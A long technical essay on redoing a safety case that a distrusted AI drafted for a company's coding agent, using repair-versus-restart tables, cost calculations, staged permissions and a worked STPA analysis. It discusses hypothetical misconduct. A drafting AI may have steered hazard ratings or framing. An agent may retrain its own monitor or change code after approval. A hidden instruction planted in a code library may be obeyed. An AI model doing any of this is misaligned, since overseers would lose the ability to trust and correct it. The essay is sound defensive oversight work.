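The company can use the same logic even if the coding agent hasn't changed, by treating a decision it no longer trusts as if the decision had changed. The assessor finds the highest decision in the register graded "AI alone" or "reviewed draft", and people remake that decision, then everything that depends on it. If that decision is the hazard list or anything above it, the company has to restart the case. This extends the IEC rule, which engineers use for changes to equipment and software.

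The amount of work varies greatly between cases. Suppose people had set the payroll system's boundary and listed its hazards before the AI rated their severity. The company could keep the list, rate the hazards again and redo the work that depended on the ratings. For the coding agent, the boundary is graded "AI alone", so the company has to start again from the boundary. It can keep the manager's memo, though someone should check whether a wider boundary adds any losses.

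The result depends on an accurate register. If an engineer wrongly remembers drawing the boundary and the assessor accepts it without a record, the company will start too low and keep the AI's framing. The rule that attributes unrecorded decisions to the AI guards against this.

Later decisions can also affect earlier ones. If the AI rated a hazard as negligible and an engineer then deleted it from the hazard list, the AI influenced the list even though people wrote it. Before keeping a list that people made, the assessor should check whether any entries were removed after the AI rated them.

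### The argument for repair

Of the three positions, repair is the closest to ordinary industrial practice, and Boeing and the regulators chose it for the 737 MAX. Starting again may not always be more thorough. The IChemE Safety Centre reports that when companies repeat a HAZOP on the same plant, the team usually finds fewer significant problems after two or three cycles. It therefore recommends a Delta HAZOP instead, in which an experienced team looks for changes since the last study, especially gradual ones that nobody noticed. This may uncover more serious risks than another complete study.

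However, a Delta HAZOP requires at least one good earlier study of the plant in operation. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends considering a redo if the plant has since had a significant incident, or if the earlier team lacked the right experience. The coding agent's list does not qualify as a good earlier study. Findings may also have declined because teams consulted the last report and overlooked the same things again, rather than because earlier studies were thorough.

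The other arguments for repair hold even if the existing case is a poor starting point. New teams also miss hazards, as the two hospital groups did when they both overlooked omitted doses. A restart takes time away from other safety work, because engineers who spend three months rewriting claims about the merge gate that were already sound are not fixing the monitor. If the restart takes too long, managers may lose patience and cut it short.

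A repair that includes a blind analysis achieves much of what a restart would, because either way the company ends up with the same merged list of 36 hazards. But after a repair, the AI's boundary, severity ratings and acceptance criteria stay in place unless someone finds a specific reason to change them. If the AI underrated hazard 14, the leaked access key, it will probably stay underrated, because the blind team also listed that hazard and nobody would count it as a gap.

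Restarting from the highest decision the AI controlled is therefore the best default. This removes the AI's framing while keeping work the AI could not have shaped. Repairing the existing case instead is reasonable if the possible losses are moderate and the blind analysis finds few problems.

### A table for making the decision

There appears to be no published table for this choice. The one below bases it on the grade of each decision, the severity of the possible losses and the result of the blind analysis. A loss is severe if the company could not put it right, such as the release of its customer database. A severe gap is a missing hazard that could cause such a loss. The AI "controlled" a decision if the decision was graded "AI alone" or "reviewed draft".

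| Highest decision the AI controlled | Moderate losses at most, no severe gap | Severe losses possible, no severe gap found | Severe gap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary or losses | Repair, after people make that decision again | Restart from that decision | Restart from that decision |
| Hazard list | Repair | Compare the costs | Restart from the hazard list |
| Severity, division into claims, or acceptance criteria | Repair | Repair by redoing that decision and everything below it | Do the same, add the hazard and find out why people missed it |
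| Tests or defeaters | Repair | Repair with tests and defeaters from people who have not seen the old ones | Do the same, add the hazard and find out why people missed it |

People have to judge the possible losses themselves when deciding which column applies. They can't rely on the AI's severity ratings, because an AI that wanted to avoid a restart could have rated everything as moderate.

Finding a severe gap is stronger evidence than finding none, because a blind team can miss what the AI missed. So a good result does not rescue a case in the top row if severe losses are possible. In the lower two rows, people made the hazard list, so a severe gap is probably an ordinary omission. The company can add the missing hazard without distrusting the rest of the list, unless the same oversight is likely to have affected other entries.

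The coding agent belongs in the top row because the AI set the boundary, and in the right-hand column because the blind team found that the agent could retrain its own monitor. The company should restart from the boundary. It would have to do so even if the blind team had found nothing severe, because a leaked key could open the customer database.

ABB recommends that a competent person or team assess the effect of a change and that an independent person or team approve the assessment. The same division makes sense here. The manager who approved the original case could be embarrassed by a restart, so someone else should decide whether a repair is enough.

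### When a restart is worth its cost

If severe losses are possible but the blind team found no severe gap in a hazard list that the AI drafted, the company can compare the expected costs of repair and restart. Suppose that a restart costs $0.4 million more. After a repair, there is a 10% chance that a severe hazard remains unaddressed, either because it is missing from the list or because the AI's ratings or claims conceal how serious it is. After a restart, the chance is 4%. If *L* is the loss from an unaddressed severe hazard, the restart pays when

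(0.10 − 0.04) × *L* > $0.4 million

which means that *L* must exceed about $6.7 million.

This treats the loss as certain if the hazard remains. If the hazard has only a 50% chance of causing an accident before the company retires the system, the accident would have to cost more than about $13.3 million.

Very little of the extra $0.4 million is for finding hazards. Perry and Myers's estimates for a typical week-long analysis of a chemical process, published in the engineering magazine CEP in 2013, add up to about 214 hours for a team of five. At $150 an hour, that is about $32,000, and the company pays for a blind analysis whether it repairs the case or restarts it. The extra money goes mainly toward rebuilding the argument, running new tests and doing without the agent for longer.

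Perry and Myers cut the total to about 140 hours, partly by filling in likely hazards and safeguards before the team met. A blind team cannot save time by starting from the old list.

The threshold changes a great deal with the two probabilities.

| Chance of an unaddressed severe hazard after a repair | Chance after a restart | Restart pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | $20 million |
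| 10% | 4% | $6.7 million |
| 20% | 4% | $2.5 million |
| 30% | 4% | $1.5 million |
| 30% | 25% | $8 million |

Steering makes the 10% particularly hard to estimate. An assessor might reach that figure by estimating that four hazards are missing and that each has a 2.6% chance of being severe, since 1 − 0.974⁴ is about 0.10. If the AI left out hazards that people find difficult to spot, 15 might be missing, and the chance that at least one is severe would rise to 33%. If the AI also preferred to omit severe hazards, so that each missing one had a 10% chance of being severe, that chance would rise to 79%. Past experience helps little, because engineers' records of severe omissions come from lists that, as far as anyone knows, nobody steered.

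Steering can also weaken the argument for a restart, as the last row of the table shows. If the AI left out hazards because they are hard to find, a new team may miss them too. If steering raises the chance of an unaddressed severe hazard to 30% after a repair and 25% after a restart, the restart prevents less harm than it did in the original calculation.

The company would then gain more from a different search method, such as tracing paths through code and permissions, than from another team using the same one. A restart makes this easier. Primatech's *Key Questions and Answers in Process Safety* notes that a company replacing an analysis can choose a new method, while changing methods may be impractical when revising one.

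The company may not need a precise probability. A restart pays in every row of the table if the possible loss is $50 million and in no row if it is $1 million. Estimating the probability more carefully is worth the effort only if the loss is between those amounts.

### What the agent may do in the meantime

While the company repairs or restarts the case, it has to decide whether the agent can keep working. OSHA's approach to chemical plants that have shut down is a useful model. An employer does not have to analyse a process while it is shut down and empty of highly hazardous chemicals. But if the five-year limit passes during the shutdown, the employer must revalidate the analysis before bringing the chemicals back.

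The coding agent's permissions correspond to the chemicals. If the company has removed the permissions that could lead to severe harm, it can take as long as it needs over the safety case. It should not restore a permission until it has finished the part of the case that covers that permission.

Switching the agent off completely is the simplest restriction, but it can create new problems. OSHA warns that a long shutdown can introduce new hazards into a plant. Engineers who lose the coding agent might paste the company's code into another AI tool that has no safety case, or fall behind on security fixes that the agent used to write. Before it turns the agent off, the company should ask what people will do instead.

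A middle course is to let the agent do work that cannot cause severe harm and return its permissions in stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company does first |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Read selected repositories and suggest changes as text | Removes its write access, cluster access and keys, and restores a monitor that the agent cannot have altered |
| After the new hazard analysis | Write to production repositories through the merge gate | Rebuilds the claims about code changes, including hazards from tired approvers |
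| After the new argument for the cluster | Start training jobs, except those that could replace the monitor | Tests what the jobs can change as well as their size |
| After approval of the whole case | Use every permission that the new case covers | Has an independent person review the case |

Removing a permission is safer than asking people to watch the agent more closely. The company cannot rely on the existing monitor, because the agent may already have changed it, and the engineers who would watch the agent already approve hundreds of merges a day. The FAA's temporary order after the first 737 MAX crash had the same weakness.

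The early stages will still need some checking. An agent that can only suggest text could suggest code with a hidden flaw, and an engineer could copy it into production. The company should therefore limit the first stage to repositories where people have time to read every suggestion.

Temporary arrangements can also last for years. The IChemE Safety Centre advises reviewers to check how long temporary changes have been in place and to focus on those the company has extended. Each of the agent's restrictions therefore needs an end date and a named owner. If the company has not finished the relevant part of the case by that date, the restriction should stay, and someone outside the project should decide whether the agent can continue even its limited work.

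## Carrying out a restart and reusing old evidence

The company can begin the restart at the system boundary, the highest-level decision the drafting AI controlled, because it has limited the coding agent to suggesting text. The blind team's list of 30 hazards helps, but engineers still have to work out how each hazard could arise, what would prevent it, and what evidence would show that the prevention works.

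### Choosing the analysts and their sources

The blind team is the natural choice for this work if it still has not seen the old list. A company that expects to restart should therefore have other people compare the two lists, and keep the old list from the team until the new analysis is finished.

People can absorb the old argument without reading the list. An engineer who learned how the agent works from the AI's system description, or who reviewed its test plans, should not join the team. Neither should anyone who reports to the manager who approved the old case. Bloomfield and Rushby note that for critical systems, how independent verifiers must be from developers depends on how critical the system is. Applying the same principle to hazard analysts would justify an outside team leader for an agent that could release the customer database.

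In a small company, everyone competent to redo the analysis may have read the old case. An outsider can then choose the losses, the boundary and the questions, while insiders only supply facts. If insiders also have to analyse hazards, each should first write down what they remember of the old list and seal the page. Reviewers can later use these pages to see which hazards the insiders may have recalled rather than found. Because of this possible recall, agreement between the old and new lists would be weak evidence that the old list was sound, but a hazard that appears only on the new list would be no less useful.

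The team works from code, permissions, logs and interviews. Someone outside the team first removes any comments, guides and change descriptions that the drafting AI may have written. When Tetteh and colleagues ran their hazard-analysis tool on itself, one danger it identified was a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The drafting AI could have steered the analysis without tampering, by calling the monitor's retraining "maintenance" in a code comment.

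Logs of the agent's jobs can reveal undocumented uses. In interviews, the analysts should ask approvers to go through yesterday's merges, because an approver who is asked about hazards may repeat the old list.

### Losses and hazards in STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard-analysis method developed at MIT and based on Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, find the control actions that could be unsafe, and explain how each could occur.

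The team starts by asking what each person with a stake in the system could lose. The manager's memo already lists outages, leaked data and wasted computing. The team adds loss of oversight of the agent and harm to other organisations.

The next step is to set the system boundary. The handbook advises including the parts of the system that its designers have some control over. The company decides how many merges each approver handles, so the approvers belong inside the boundary, although the drafting AI left them out. Other companies' servers stay outside, but damage to them still counts as a loss.

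In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The team writes five hazards.

| System-level hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| A. Production systems run code that nobody has properly reviewed | Outages, leaked data |
| B. Data leaves the company without permission | Leaked data |
| C. The agent acts where nobody can observe or stop it | All five |
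| D. The cluster spends its capacity on work nobody needs | Wasted computing, outages |
| E. The agent interferes with outside systems | Harm to other organisations |

The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level, because gaps are harder to see in a long list. Most entries on the old list, such as "the agent deletes files", describe what one component does, and so do many of the blind team's 30. STPA deals with such behaviour in its later steps, so the team sets its own list aside and fits each entry into the analysis afterwards.

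Turning a hazard round gives a constraint. For hazard C, the agent must not act where nobody can observe or stop it.

### The control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of the controllers, the actions they take, what they control and the feedback they receive. Controllers with more authority go higher up. The table below shows five of the coding agent's control loops.

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
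|---|---|---|---|
| Merge approver | Approves or rejects a merge | Production code | The code and the agent's summary of it |
| Coding agent | Starts a training job | Cluster | Results of the job |
| Scheduler | Accepts or rejects a job | Cluster | Size of the job |
| Duty engineer | Suspends the agent | Coding agent | The monitor's alerts |
| Deployment script | Installs a retrained monitor | Monitor | Notice that the job has finished |

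Drawing the structure can expose flaws before any further analysis. The deployment script receives a signal that a job has finished, but no feedback on whether the new monitor works. The duty engineer has authority over the agent but depends on alerts from a monitor that the agent can retrain.

An arrow in the STPA diagram means only that someone can send a command, not that the recipient will obey it. This is a sensible starting point for analyzing an AI agent.

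### From a training job to a safety requirement

In the third step, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table lists these for "the agent starts a training job".

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not start the monitor's scheduled retraining after engineers add newly discovered attacks to the training data. | C |
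| Provided | The agent starts a job that will replace the monitor when no person has approved the job's code. | C |
| Wrong time or order | The agent changes the code after an engineer approves it, then starts the job. | C |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because starting a job has no duration. The team analyses "stop a training job" separately. | None |

Every entry has to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe. The old hazard 17, an oversized job, also belongs in the "provided" row, because the size of the job is the circumstance that makes the action unsafe.

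The handbook calls the four categories "provably complete". Even if this is right, the categories cover only the ways an action can be unsafe. The team still has to think of the circumstances that make it unsafe, and an analyst who never asks what a job produces could fill in all four rows without mentioning the monitor.

STPA analyses the worst case, so the team cannot drop an entry because a safeguard exists or the event seems unlikely. The handbook reports that engineers on real projects often wrongly dismissed hazards with plausible causes as marginal or extremely unlikely. The worst-case rule also makes it harder to hide a hazard by rating it low early on.

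The fourth step explains how harm could come about. Analysts look for reasons why a controller would give an unsafe command, and for ways in which a safe command could still go wrong. For the monitor, the team writes three scenarios:

- The agent starts the job because its instructions describe retraining the monitor as routine.
- An attacker hides an instruction in a code library, and the agent follows it and retrains the monitor.
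- An engineer approves and starts a proper job, but the cluster fetches the latest version of the code, which the agent has changed since the approval.

In the last scenario the agent never starts a job. A rule that only banned it from doing so would leave this route open. The team therefore writes a broader safety requirement:

> The cluster must not install a new monitor unless a named engineer has approved the exact code and data used to train it, and the monitor has passed a detection test that the agent cannot read or change.

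The company could meet the requirement, for example, by taking away the agent's access to the training code or by having the cluster check that the code matches the approved version. Engineers can test either design by changing the code after approval and checking that the cluster does not install the result. People also have to decide how much misconduct the monitor must detect to pass.

### What STPA does well and what it can miss

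The retrained monitor shows why STPA suits software agents, because no component breaks and each does what its designers intended. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that fault trees, HAZOP and similar tools assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete for systems that depend heavily on computers.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The causes it identifies range from a software bug to security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown. The paper takes its list of hazards from an existing threat model, so it shows that STPA can explain how known hazards arise in such a system but gives less evidence about whether STPA can find hazards that nobody has listed.

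Leveson and Mylius both favour STPA. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared it with two older methods, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements, but it took the most time. The students had learned the methods in tutorials, so experienced engineers might get different results.

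The time needed is a serious objection. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At an assumed 15 minutes per scenario, that is 80 hours of team meetings. Mylius answers that companies can begin with the worst losses, and cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Catching the defects they found earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

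Mylius also considers the objection that STPA is subjective because it does not produce probabilities, and replies that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are scarce. Expert judgement is a reasonable way to find hazards, but finding hazards this way does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. People still have to choose acceptance criteria for the rebuilt safety case.

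A control structure usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how a fire could spread. This omission matters little for a coding agent, but an STPA of the Nimrod would have needed another method to deal with fuel leaking near a hot pipe.

### When another AI can help

In the method used by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, people choose the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. A language model then proposes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer rejects the wrong ones and adds others. This saves work on the longest steps, but the engineer may search less thoroughly after seeing the model's proposals. In a restart, the team should finish all four steps and freeze a dated copy before any AI contributes.

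The AI that suggests hazards should come from a different developer than the drafting AI, although this is only a modest precaution because models from different companies make many of the same errors. The suggesting AI may propose new hazards, but it may not delete, merge or rank hazards. A person accepts or rejects each suggestion and records the reason.

An AI that sees the team's work may also copy the team's way of thinking. Siddique assumes this reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards by 30%. The company could therefore run the AI once with only the code and permissions, and again with the team's analysis.

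### Opening the old hazard list

The old list has six hazards that the blind team missed. The company keeps them because a hazard can be real even if a distrusted AI identified it. The team first checks that each could happen on the real system, since the drafting AI could have padded its list with trivial or impossible hazards to use up reviewers' time.

The team must then place each old entry in the new analysis, as an unsafe control action or a loss scenario. Suppose one of the six entries is "a training job fills the shared disk", which belongs under hazard D. Another is "the agent copies code in breach of its licence", which fits none of the five system-level hazards. The handbook treats an unsafe action without a matching hazard as a sign that a hazard may be missing, so the team adds legal claims to the losses and a sixth hazard that could lead to them.

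The team keeps the hazard but discards the severity rating and control that the AI assigned to it. For example, the backups listed for hazard 11 would not deal with altered security logs. People who have not seen the old ratings should reassess severity from the losses.

The wording often needs revising too. For example, "the agent leaks an access key" becomes "the agent writes an access key for the customer database to a log that outsiders can read". The new wording states the circumstances, and people are unlikely to rate it as moderate.

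### Rebuilding the argument and sorting the evidence

The new argument has one claim for each system-level hazard, and under each claim are the safety requirements that prevent that hazard. Its side-claim must now be that these hazards and requirements cover everything that matters.

People should write the argument themselves. Mylius cites Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that using language models to generate safety arguments should be considered experimental until research shows it is valid.

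Engineers return to the old evidence only after this. For each item, they ask which new claim it could support, who designed the test, and whether the system has changed since.

| Old evidence | New claim it could support | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The merge gate blocked 400 of 400 unapproved merges | The gate blocks unapproved production code while its settings are unchanged | Use it |
| The cluster rejected 60 of 60 oversized jobs | No training job exceeds its quota | Repeat the test |
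| A survey found that typical access keys open nothing sensitive | None | Leave it out |

The merge test is usable because an engineer planned it before she opened the AI's version, and engineers ran it. Someone still has to confirm that the gate still runs the software that was tested. With no failures in 400 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.75%, if the attempts were typical. The new claim is narrower than the old one because the agent may be able to change the gate's settings.

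The AI drafted the plan for the quota test, and an engineer edited it. If all 60 jobs were far above the quota, the test provides little evidence about a job just over it or about 50 small jobs started together. Engineers should write a new plan that includes both cases.

The survey of keys supported only the old severity rating for hazard 14, which the company has discarded.

The company reopens every defeater that the AI closed. For the coding agent, this means every defeater, because the only record of how they were closed is the AI's summary. An engineer may close one again with the same evidence. For example, the load test still resolves the doubt about heavy load if someone checks how it was run. People should write their own doubts about the new argument before they read the old defeaters.

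Several new claims have no evidence at all:

- The agent cannot change the merge gate's settings.
- Approvers read the code that they approve.
- The cluster installs only approved monitors.
- Copies of the agent cannot combine their permissions to do what one copy may not.

Each claim gets an owner and a test. For instance, engineers could test the approvers by adding known flaws to some merge requests and counting how many the approvers catch, provided that none of these flaws reach production.

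### When to stop searching

No team can show that it has found every hazard, so the company needs to decide in advance what will count as enough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe hazard and requirements work as a loop that continues until it stabilises.

The coding agent's team could stop when it meets four conditions:

- Every control action has an entry, or a reason for having none, for all four ways of being unsafe.
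- Every entry from the old list and every known incident has a place in the analysis.
- The team has analysed the new controls for hazards of their own.
- A fresh search, by people or a method not yet used, finds no new severe hazard.

The new controls can themselves cause harm. For example, if only one engineer can approve a new monitor and that engineer is on holiday, the company may run an outdated monitor for weeks.

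*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check whether the set is complete. This could help with the fourth step, where the conditions above are weakest.

A fresh search that finds nothing is only moderately reassuring. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that a severe hazard is still missing, and that a fresh search would find such a hazard half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. A second search of the same quality lowers it to about 6%, but only if the two searches do not tend to miss the same hazards.

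### How a restart can fail

The drafting AI's framing can return through ordinary documents. For example, the team may use a company template whose headings came from the old case, or copy a diagram from an internal page that the AI wrote. The handbook says engineers can often reuse control structures from earlier applications. This usually saves time, but here it could bring back the old boundary. Someone outside the team should trace each part of the new control structure to a piece of code, a permission, a log or an interview.

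Published lists of AI hazards, like suggestions from another AI, are better used as a check after the team has written its own list. A copied list looks thorough but could describe almost any company. A useful entry names a permission, component or person in this system.

Lack of time is a more common problem. The fourth step is the longest and comes last, so a late project is likely to cut it short. A better way to save time, which Mylius suggests, is to draw the full control structure but follow only the unsafe actions that lead to the most important losses. The company can then withhold any permission whose hazards the team has not finished analysing.

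### The doubts that the new case must declare

Even a careful restart leaves doubts, and people who rely on the new case need to know about them. For the coding agent, the case could include a statement like this:

> Four people who had not seen the earlier safety case carried out the hazard analysis. Comparing their first list with the old one suggested that at least four hazards were on neither. They may have found some of these since, but hazards that are hard to imagine could remain. Six hazards and the merge test come from the earlier case, which a distrusted AI helped write. The company does not know whether that AI left hazards out on purpose. Nobody has yet tested whether copies of the agent can combine their permissions, so the company is allowed to run only one copy at a time.

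The statement also needs to name the events that would reopen the case, such as a new tool, a change to the agent's permissions, or an incident the analysis did not anticipate. Without this list, the company could keep relying on the new case after the system has changed, as Boeing did with its assessment of MCAS.
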